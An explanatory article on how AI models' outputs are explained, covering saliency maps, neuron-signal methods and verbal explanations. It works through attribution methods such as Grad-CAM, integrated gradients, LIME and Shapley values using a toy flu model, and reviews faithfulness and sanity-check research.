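# Saliency maps, neuron signals and verbal explanations: three ways to show people why an AI model gave its output

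## What the three kinds of explanation show, and what each leaves out

Perceptive interpretability refers to explanations of an AI model that a person can understand directly, by looking at a marked picture or reading a sentence. In *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Tjoa and Guan (2019) distinguish these from explanations that require mathematical work, and sort the perceptive ones into three kinds. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that contributed to the output. A signal method shows what stimulates the neurons inside a network. A verbal explanation gives reasons in words or in logical form. Tjoa and Guan wrote partly for clinicians, who are responsible for what they do with a model's output.

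### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or a 1 for each symptom a patient has and a 0 for each one the patient lacks. A neuron is one step of the calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function replaces any negative sum with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's activations as inputs, and the last layer gives the network's output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. A training program adjusts the weights in small steps, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the right answers.

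A very small network makes this concrete. The flu model takes two inputs, fever and cough, each 0 or 1. It has one hidden neuron, meaning a neuron between the inputs and the output, with activation

h = max(0, 1 − fever − cough)

and it outputs a flu score of 1 − h. Only four patients are possible.

| Fever | Cough | 1 − fever − cough | h | Flu score (1 − h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
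| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The score is 0 for the patient with neither symptom and 1 for everyone else, so a second symptom adds nothing. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a network like this to show how methods for scoring inputs can fail. When both inputs are 1, setting just one of them to 0 doesn't change the output.

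The flu model needs no explanation method because anyone can follow its arithmetic, which also makes it convenient for checking whether an explanation is right. A network that labels photographs may have millions of weights, with nothing to indicate what each one means. An engineer can print a complete and correct list of every weight and activation for a given photograph, but nobody could tell from it why the output was "cat". Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write that the term "black box" is used because most such models have a structure too complex for people to understand how they work. Ordinary training does not supply reasons either, because it adjusts the weights towards right answers without producing a justification at any step. A language model can write out reasons on request, but the same sort of calculation produces that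 text too.

### The three kinds

Tjoa and Guan define perceptive interpretability loosely, as whatever "can be humanly perceived", which is often something people will consider obvious. The journal version of their survey, *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2021), puts "obvious" in quotation marks, and its list of open problems suggests why.

A saliency map gives each component of an input a value, and a large magnitude means that the component was a significant reason for the output. The survey's example, which is also about flu but involves a different model, uses LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single input. LIME gives headache and sneezing positive values for the prediction "flu", and gives weight and the absence of fatigue negative ones. The map doesn't show how the network combined these components. For the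 patient in the last row of the table, who has both symptoms, a saliency map consists of two numbers, and no two numbers can show that either symptom alone would have produced the same score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the same gap for text, where scores for single words don't capture the words' joint effects, and reviews methods that score pairs of words or phrases instead. Tjoa and Guan made a different criticism, that the formulas behind several popular heatmaps rest on rules of thumb and deserve stronger evidence than a visual check that the bright region is on the right object.

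Signal methods look inside the network. Some turn a layer's activations back into an image, to show what information the layer has kept. Others search for an input that makes a chosen neuron's activation as large as possible. In image networks, neurons in the early layers respond to lines and curves, and neurons in deeper layers to complex things such as faces, so the resulting pictures range from simple patterns to surreal mixtures of dog snouts and ears. These pictures don't show how the neuron affects the output. In the flu model, h is largest for a patient with no symptoms. Someone who knew only that, and not that the output subtracts h, could easily take the neuron for a faulty flu detector. Tjoa and Guan asked what people are supposed to do with these pictures, and whether a search that ends in dog faces might end in some other strange image after a minor alteration.

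Verbal explanations include rules and sentences. One rule set quoted in the survey contains the line "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables", which maps conditions to a choice of food. Another system justifies a product's five-star rating by quoting a few words from the review about a "very pleasant ruby red-amber color". For the flu model, the rule "the score is 1 if the patient has a fever or a cough" matches all four rows, but it leaves out h, and a network with quite different internal workings could satisfy it too. Tjoa and Guan point out that when a second neural network writes or selects the words, that process is itself a black box and is hard to repair when the text is wrong.

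The rest of Tjoa and Guan's classification is mostly interpretability through mathematical structure. They imagine a model that predicts heart attacks from a hundred facts about each person. An analysis of the data finds the direction in this hundred-dimensional space that best predicts an attack, and that direction depends on eating, exercise and sleep, and hardly at all on job or neighbourhood. This is informative only to readers who know what a direction in such a space is. Tjoa and Guan say such results need one more layer of cognitive processing before a person can interpret them. They see weaknesses in both families of methods. When a heatmap marks the wrong thing, the map and the method that made it may give no clue about how to fix the error. Mathematical analysis can keep much more detail, but people see the pattern easily only after someone has reduced it to a few dimensions, which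 may remove detail that mattered. The two families also overlap more than the survey's diagram suggests. LIME appears in both, because its output is a marked input and it works by solving an optimization problem.

### The highlighted cat

Tjoa and Guan's example of an obvious explanation is a photograph that a model has labelled "cat", with the cat cut out or highlighted. They give two warnings about it.

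One limitation of saliency maps is that the model remains a black box. The highlight shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network computed from them. The network may have responded to an animal's ears, its fur or a texture no person would notice, so the highlight gives little help in predicting what it will do with the next photograph.

The other warning is that the model may have used the background. Suppose most of the cats in the training photographs sat on sofas. A network could then reach the right label largely from the sofa, and an outline of the cat would hide this. This problem is more serious than the first because the explanation is wrong, not just incomplete. It is also harder to notice, because the viewer knows where the cat is and a highlight there looks correct whatever the network did.

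### Overlaps and gaps in the classification

The three kinds are defined partly by how an explanation is made and partly by what it looks like, so some methods fit two of them. The clearest case is guided backpropagation, which passes a signal backwards through the network towards the input and discards negative values along the way. Tjoa and Guan list it as a signal method because it works on the signals inside the network, but it produces a value for every pixel, which people view as a heatmap. A rationale, which quotes part of the input text as the reason for the output, is both a verbal explanation and a highlight.

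Later work has made the three kinds of explanation even harder to separate. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) describes ways to turn the scores of a saliency map into sentences, using templates or a language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines systems in which one component puts a network's activations into words and another reconstructs the activations from those words. These systems combine signal methods with verbal ones.

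The three kinds do not include explanation by example, in which a system explains a label by showing similar cases. Wan and colleagues, who classify explanations in image recognition partly by the form in which people receive them, put such examples in a separate class.

### Faithful, plausible, understood

For any kind of explanation, we can ask separately whether it is true of the model, whether people find it convincing, and whether seeing it helps them understand the model better.

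Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the usual terms for two qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. They regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation loses some detail. They also argue that human judges cannot measure it, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's working would already understand the model. Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore measures plausibility. If a model labels a photo "cat", people may find a heatmap that highlights the cat convincing even if the model relied on the sofa behind it.

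Faithfulness also does not depend on whether the output is correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer together with an accurate account of how it arose. Such an account may look poor to a reader but still be the most useful thing the model could supply. The danger is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's real grounds.

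Understanding has to be tested separately, by having people use what they have learned, for example to predict the model's output on a new case. Sun uses a wider term, utility, for whether an explanation helps people reach a goal, and treats it as separate from the other two properties. Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show why usefulness doesn't prove faithfulness. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People who use it will do better at their task because the sensible-looking highlights show them which outputs are correct, even though every highlight is a false account of how the model works.

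Tjoa and Guan observed that many researchers assume their method is obviously interpretable and never test it on people. They allowed that this assumption is sometimes harmless, for instance when a model follows accepted knowledge in its field. Their 2019 tables list human studies for 4 of 23 saliency methods, 2 of 6 verbal methods and none of 9 signal methods, excluding entries where they judged a human study not applicable.

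In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted many more papers and found an even lower share. They searched a database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. The figure is probably too low, because the search left out workshop papers and missed any paper that described its study in other words. Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had evaluated with users. The true share is uncertain, but on either count most papers offer no evidence from people. Many of the existing studies asked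 participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, which is a question about plausibility.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) shows that the three properties do not always occur together. The researchers removed any doubt about faithfulness by explaining two models simple enough to read directly, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a decision tree. Both predicted a person's risk of disease from up to seven measurements. Two hundred people in the United Kingdom, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw four kinds of explanation. Each explanation came with two statements, which participants marked as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false but had no bearing on the other.

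People best understood a chart of how the prediction changed as two of the seven measurements varied, and 85% correctly judged a statement that the chart gave enough information to assess. Another statement claimed that these two measurements were the most influential of the seven. Nobody could know this from the chart, but most people still marked the statement true or false. Across the four kinds of explanation, at most 39% recognised that they could not tell, not far above the third expected from guessing. Reluctance to choose "cannot infer" in a quiz may explain some of this, and each person judged only one such statement per explanation. But participants who read too much into an explanation were also more confident in their answers than those who saw its limits.

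## Making a saliency map

The person making a saliency map first chooses which output to explain, what to compare it with, how large the scored parts should be, and which method to run. The meaning of the scores depends on these choices. Access to the model limits the choice of method, because some methods need the network's weights and activations and others need only its outputs.

### Which output, and compared with what

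An image classifier calculates a raw score for each class. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the probability of "cat" can rise because the cat score rose or because the dog score fell. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score to synthesise a typical image for each class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They also used it for their saliency maps. A map of the probability is also valid, but some pixels may be bright only because they count against another class.

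Most heatmaps come without a statement of which question they answer. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort the possible questions along two axes. The first is the reference frame. A pointwise map explains why the model chose "husky", while a contrastive map explains why it chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". The second is granularity, meaning whether the question is about a single class, such as huskies, or a group, such as dogs. To adapt an existing method to a question, they change the number that the method explains, which is based on the model's class scores.

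| Question | Number to explain |
|---|---|
| Why a husky? | f(husky) |
| Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | f(husky) − f(shih-tzu) |
| Why a dog? | sum of f over all dog breeds |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | f(sports car) − sum of f over the other cars |
| Why a car and not a truck? | sum of f over cars − sum of f over trucks |

With gradient methods that keep the sign of each score, the contrastive map for two classes is one class's map minus the other's. Suppose the dog's nose raises the husky score and the shih-tzu score equally. The nose then gets zero in the contrastive map, although it may be one of the brightest places in the pointwise map. Anyone who mistook the contrastive map for a pointwise one would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the nose.

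One of Elisha and colleagues' groups contains ten kinds of car, so the formula for the fourth question in the table subtracts the scores of nine cars from the sports car's score, and those nine scores can dominate the result. Dividing their sum by nine would compare the sports car with the average of the other cars, which may be closer to what a user meant.

### Grain and access

The scored part can be a pixel, a region, a word or a single measurement. Pixel scores give the finest detail, but a single pixel means little on its own and the maps tend to be speckled. Regions are easier to read, though their outlines depend on the program that divided the image. Smaller parts also require more computation if a method tests one part at a time, because it must run the model once for each part. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph needs 196 runs if the parts are 16-by-16-pixel squares, and 50,176 runs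 if they are single pixels.

*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) separates methods that only query a model from methods that use its activations or gradients. Someone using a commercial model over the internet can usually only query it. Query-only methods work best when the model returns a probability or a score. If it returns only a label, a change in the input that nearly altered the label looks the same as one that had no effect.

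### Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues started from a model that is just a weighted sum of pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one photograph it behaves approximately like one, and the gradients are the weights. If S is the class score and x the photograph, the map is

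score(i, j) = largest |∂S/∂x(i, j, c)| over the colour channels c

To make the map, a program runs the photograph through the network and calculates the gradients in one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights. It then removes the gradients' signs and keeps the largest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel.

The result is a sensitivity map, which shows where a small change would alter the score, not how much each pixel contributed to it. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value, a method called gradient × input, comes closer to measuring contribution, because each term in a weighted sum is a weight times a value. Gradients also depend on units. A model's gradient for body temperature is 1.8 times as large per degree Celsius as per degree Fahrenheit, so changing units could move temperature up or down a ranking of the inputs.

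### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing where it responded and how strongly. Class activation mapping (CAM) works on networks that average each of the last feature maps to a single number and then take a weighted sum of those numbers as the class score. It uses the same weights but skips the averaging:

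M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ is feature map k and wₖ is its weight for the chosen class. Averaging M over all positions gives the class score, apart from any constant, so the map shows which positions the score came from. Few networks end this way by default. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM* that a network rebuilt and retrained for CAM mislabelled 33.4% of photographs, compared with 30.4% for the original.

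Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by using gradients in place of the weights. Where y is the class score,

αₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are two feature maps, one for ears (α = 0.5) and one for wheels (α = −0.2). A position with an ear activation of 4 and a wheel activation of 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position with no ear activation and a wheel activation of 5 gets −1, which the formula replaces with 0.

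The calculation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. For the VGG network it produces a 14 by 14 grid, which a program enlarges to cover the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its neurons respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and still retain information about position. To recover fine detail, they multiplied the enlarged grid by a guided backpropagation map. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this combination can miss inputs that count against the class, because guided backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass.

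### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. Tjoa and Guan give this version of the rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₘ aₘw⁺ₘⱼ] Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the later layer, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the earlier layer, and w⁺ᵢⱼ is the weight between them, with negative weights counted as zero. The sum over m covers every neuron that feeds neuron j. If a neuron with relevance 6 receives activations of 2 and 1 through weights of 1 and 4, its inputs contribute 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 4 = 4, so they get relevance 2 and 4. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The method needs only one backward pass through the network, but someone must write a rule for each type of layer.

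The method's original rules often give nearly the same result as a gradient, though they look very different. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the rules reduce to gradient × input in networks whose activation functions are made of straight pieces, such as the one that replaces negative sums with zero.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, instead shares out the difference between the output for this input and the output for a reference input. It also needs only one backward sweep. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) object that both methods can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. For example, max(0, x − 1 − y) and max(0, max(0, x − 1) − y) are always equal when x and y are zero or more. At x = 3 and y = 1, with a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT's basic rules give 1.5 and −0.5 for the first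 and 2 and −1 for the second. This is a fault if the scores are meant to describe only how outputs depend on inputs, but less clearly so if they are meant to describe the calculation inside the network.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method also measures a difference from a reference, which they call the baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradients along the way. With input x, baseline x′ and output F, the score for part i is

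IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores obey a sum rule called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores therefore account for the whole change in output and can be summed over groups of parts. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the predicted activity score and all other pairs contributed −3%. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that the scores also stay the same when temperatures are converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius, provided that the model and baseline are converted too.

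In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced steps. Between 20 and 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By the sum rule, there were too few steps if the scores do not add up to roughly the change in output.

### Methods that only query the model

Occlusion hides one part of the input, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

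scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x with part i hidden)

Selvaraju and colleagues found that occlusion and Grad-CAM marked very similar regions of a photograph, and that Grad-CAM required orders of magnitude less computation. But occlusion works on any model, and its meaning is obvious.

LIME hides many parts at once, in many different combinations. It describes each altered copy z by a list of ones and zeros, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is hidden. After running the model f on every copy, it finds the constant b and weights wᵢ that make this total as small as possible:

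Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − b − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ]²

The factor π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and the weights wᵢ are the scores. For photographs the parts are usually patches of similar colour, and for text they are words. Akhtar notes that LIME's results are unstable. One reason is that the copies are a random sample, so a second run can produce different weights.

Shapley values come from the theory of how to share a cost or gain among participants. They start with every part at its baseline value and switch the parts to their actual values one by one, recording how much each switch changes the output. A part's score is its average change over every possible order:

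φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ over orders [F(after switching part i) − F(just before)]

A set of n parts has n! orders but only 2ⁿ distinct combinations to run, which is still more than a million for 20 parts. SHAP, the best-known family of tools for this, mostly relies on approximations. The simplest uses a random sample of orders, so 100 orders of 20 parts take about 2,000 runs. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that many of the combinations are unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output on them may be meaningless. Their own method is open to a similar objection, because the faded photographs between a black image and a real one are also unusual inputs.

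| Method | Access needed | Work for one map | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Most neural networks |
| CAM | Feature maps and final weights | One forward pass | Convolutional networks that average their last feature maps |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients | One forward and part of a backward pass | Convolutional networks; transformers after adaptation |
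| Layer-wise relevance propagation | All weights and activations | One forward pass and one backward sweep | Networks with a rule for every layer type |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Most neural networks |
| Occlusion | Outputs | One run per part | Any model |
| LIME | Outputs | One run per altered copy | Any model |
| Shapley values | Outputs | 2ⁿ runs for n parts, or a sample | Any model, with few parts or an approximation |

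### The flu patient with both symptoms

The flu score is 1 − h, where h = max(0, 1 − fever − cough). For this patient, 1 − fever − cough is −1, so h is 0 and the score is 1.

*Gradient.* Lowering fever from 1 to 0.9 changes the sum from −1 to −0.9, which is still negative, so h stays at 0 and the score doesn't change. The same is true of cough, so both gradients are 0.

*Removing one symptom at a time* gives each symptom a score of 0. The model also outputs 1 for a patient with only one of the symptoms, so each removal changes the output by 1 − 1 = 0.

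*Integrated gradients* uses the patient with no symptoms as the baseline. At point α on the line, fever and cough both equal α and the score is 1 − max(0, 1 − 2α). The score rises as 2α until α reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. The gradient for each symptom is therefore 1 in the first half of the line and 0 in the second, which averages to 0.5. Multiplying by the change in the symptom (1 − 0) gives each symptom a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the score for this patient minus the baseline's 0. A program using only five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, would find gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and would report 0.4 for each symptom. These total 0.8 instead of 1, so the program needs more steps.

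A symptom's *Shapley value* is its average contribution over the two possible orders of adding fever and cough. If fever is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and cough then adds nothing. If cough is added first, the contributions are reversed. Each symptom's Shapley value is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

All four pairs of numbers are correct, because they measure different things. The gradient shows that a slightly milder fever would not change the score, and the removal test shows that curing only the fever would not change it either. The other two methods divide up the whole difference in score between this patient and a healthy one. Integrated gradients increases both symptoms together, while Shapley values add them one at a time in a random order. Readers go wrong when they interpret one method's number as if it came from another. A score of 0.5 for fever does not mean that treating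 the fever would halve the flu score, nor does a score of 0 mean that the model ignores fever.

LIME can produce either answer on this patient, or one in between. If all four possible patients count equally in the fit, each symptom gets 0.5. If the actual patient instead has a weight of 1, the two patients with one symptom have 1/4 each, and the healthy patient has 1/16, each symptom gets 0.2. As the weights concentrate on the actual patient, the scores approach 0. The width of the neighbourhood is a setting in the software, and few people who see the chart will know what it was.

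Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Along the straight line from the baseline, the first input is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values switch the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in both orders. The output rises only at the second switch, so each input gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) later claimed that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy certain desirable axioms, but this needs qualification. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that it is the only symmetrical method that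 follows a single path, and they acknowledge that Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms.

### The baseline problem

A value of zero naturally means that a symptom is absent, but for most other inputs it is harder to say what "absent" means, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose someone compares the same flu patient with an average patient, who has 0.5 for each symptom. The flu model already gives the average patient a score of 1, so there is no difference in score to divide between the symptoms, and integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign 0 to each symptom.

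Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, which would rule out the average patient. They say the baseline should also carry no signal, because somebody could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its "elephant" score was zero, and a map made against that baseline would contain traces of the alteration. For photographs they suggest a black image. The formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores exactly zero. If the photograph shows a black cat on a white sofa, the map can mark the sofa but not the blackest parts of the cat. With a white baseline, the map could not mark the whitest parts of the sofa.

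You can also average the scores over several baselines. They then add up to the output minus the average output of the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out. With all four flu patients as baselines, the average baseline output is 0.75, and fever and cough get 0.125 each. Shrikumar and colleagues did something similar for DNA by shuffling each sequence many times and averaging the results. They advise users to decide what to measure differences against, which usually takes knowledge of the field. For example, a radiologist might compare a scan with a healthy scan rather than an all-black image.

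Query methods have the same problem, because hiding part of an image means replacing it with something else. A grey square, a blurred patch and a plausible piece of background are each a different baseline.

### Text and transformers

Networks that process text first turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient methods score every number in the list, and a program adds these scores to get one for the word. Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros as the baseline. No word corresponds to it, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. They applied the method to a network that identifies what kind of answer a question calls for, and found that the network treated "how many" as a sign of a number. They also found that the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer because of an accident of the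 training data.

When a model writes text, each word of its output has its own score and therefore its own map. Sundararajan and colleagues made one for every piece of a German translation and found, for instance, that "morgen" depended mostly on "morning". For a long answer, the person making the map has to choose one word to explain or add up the scores of several. It is often clearer to ask a contrastive question, such as why the model wrote "guilty" and not "innocent" at a particular point.

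Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces, which in an image are square patches, and in each layer it calculates attention weights that set how much information each piece takes from every other. Attention rollout combines these weights across all the layers into one map. This takes little compute, but the map is incomplete because attention isn't the only thing that affects the output. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes later methods that combine attention with gradients to calculate relevance for a chosen class. It also describes CAM methods as unsuitable for vision transformers, which lack convolutional layers. But Elisha and colleagues ran an adapted Grad-CAM on two vision transformers, which is possible because each patch keeps its place in a grid. Integrated gradients and the query methods work on transformers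 without redesign.

### How display changes the picture

A viewer sees colours, not scores, and the conversion from one to the other can hide or add a good deal.

How a map displays negative scores can change the shape of the area the model appears to have used. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease, showing positive scores in green and negative ones in red. The lesions had positive scores at their edges and negative scores inside. Showing only the positive scores would have made the lesions look like rings, and ignoring the signs would have made them look like solid spots. Grad-CAM drops negative scores because they probably belong to other classes, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that keeping them made the maps worse at locating the object. For contrastive maps, Elisha and colleagues keep negative scores because evidence for the alternative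 is part of the answer.

Colour scales have no fixed convention. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks strong evidence in the Grad-CAM panels, while blue marks it in the occlusion panels beside them. Most software also rescales each map so that its highest score gets the brightest colour. This makes a map of weak influences look the same as a map of strong ones. For example, the flu scores of 0.125 and 0.125 look identical to scores of 0.5 and 0.5.

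Smoothing makes a map easier to read but changes what it measures. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages their gradient maps. *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this approximates blurring the gradient itself. For the flu patient, any noisy copy in which fever and cough add up to less than 1 has a gradient of 1 for each symptom, so with enough noise the averaged scores rise above zero. Enlarging a Grad-CAM grid smooths it in a different way, turning 196 cells into soft blobs whose edges look more precise than the calculation was.

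Applying a threshold to a saliency map turns gradual differences into a sharp boundary. To draw boxes around objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept every point with at least 15% of the map's maximum value. Simonyan and colleagues took the top 5% of pixels as examples of the object and the lowest 30% as examples of the background, then used a separate program to extend both areas according to colour. Much of the resulting outline came from the colours in the photograph. Similarly, a crisp silhouette of a cat in a LIME explanation may come from the program that divided the image into patches, not from anything in the classifier.

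### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The older methods are still standard. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook from September 2026, teaches the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as the standard method that later researchers tried to improve. Grad-CAM++ works better on images with several objects of the same class, and Layer-CAM combines maps from different layers for a sharper result. Nguyen and colleagues also report medical applications, including chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

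Elisha and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SHAP and Score-CAM on convolutional networks. Score-CAM needs no gradients because it weights each feature map by the class score the network gives when that map is used to mask the image. They compared attention rollout, the adapted Grad-CAM and two relevance methods on vision transformers. They also ran iterated integrated attributions, an extension of integrated gradients to several layers that some of the same researchers had developed, on both types of network. Their SHAP maps came from GradientSHAP, which approximates SHAP values by averaging gradients between baselines and the input. A map labelled "SHAP" may therefore come from a calculation much closer to integrated gradients than to switching parts on one at a time. Readers need the name of the variant and the baseline to tell which calculation was used.

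## Checking that a saliency map reflects the model

Even when the method and baseline behind a saliency map are known, researchers still need to check whether the map depends on what the model learned. They do this by changing something whose effect they can predict, such as the model's weights or the highest-scoring part of the input, and checking whether the map or the output changes as predicted. Each test detects some bad maps but misses others, and the method that performs best often differs from test to test.

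### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network's saliency maps change when its learned weights are replaced with random numbers. They took a network that labels photographs and randomized its weights in 17 stages, starting next to the output and working back towards the input, and made a new map of the same photograph at each stage. A network with only random weights has learned nothing, so if its map matches the trained network's map, the map can't reflect anything the network learned in training.

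In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the images. The network could do this only by memorizing them, and it did no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network that learned from the true labels.

Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that edges also attract human attention, so a map of edges tends to look sensible regardless of what the network did.

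For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. The outline of the bird stayed visible through several stages of randomization, because both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, which copies some of the picture into the map. But the signs of the scores became scrambled, and the correlation between signed scores before and after randomization fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same rapid fall for integrated gradients. It also reports that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

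The flu model shows why the sign matters. Its output is 1 − h, so the weight on h is −1. If the test replaces that weight with 0.3, the output becomes 1 + 0.3h. For the patient with both symptoms, integrated gradients then gives each symptom −0.15 instead of 0.5. A heatmap that ignored signs and gave its largest score the brightest colour would look the same before and after the change.

The plain gradient is correctly 0 for both symptoms before and after the change. The hidden neuron is off for this patient, so no weight after it could make the output respond to a slightly milder symptom. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make this objection more generally in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. When they randomized the upper layers of a network and left the lower ones intact, areas such as a lake surface and grass scored low before and after. The intact layers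 barely responded to those areas, so the random layers above them had little to pass on. Another network had skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomizing one of its layers left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also have stayed much the same.

Binder and colleagues also object that the test favors noisy maps. Researchers often measure the change in a map with a similarity score for images, and two maps of random noise get close to the lowest possible score. A method that ignored the model and produced random noise would therefore seem highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks vary so erratically that they resemble noise, which may explain some of the plain gradient's success on the test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affected a map at all, but that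 researchers should not use the size of the change to choose between two methods that pass. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) sets a threshold on the similarity score to give this kind of yes-or-no result, first for a single image and then for a dataset.

### Planting a cue

The choice of images can also make a good method fail the check. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, in which case a good method should produce similar maps for both.

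They therefore built tasks in which they knew what the network had to look at. In one, they divided ten kinds of object into two groups and placed one picture from each group side by side in random order, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label was always the object from the first group, so the baboon was irrelevant. They trained a network on these pairs until it labelled about 77% of new ones correctly. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the espresso and not the baboon, whereas maps of a random network marked both. In another task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, and each network's maps marked what it had learned to identify.

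Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the weights, at least in these networks. Yona and Greenfeld accept the randomization test's principle that a map unrelated to the model is useless for explaining it. But they doubt that the test can separate the methods people use, since both methods they tested passed once the task was suitable.

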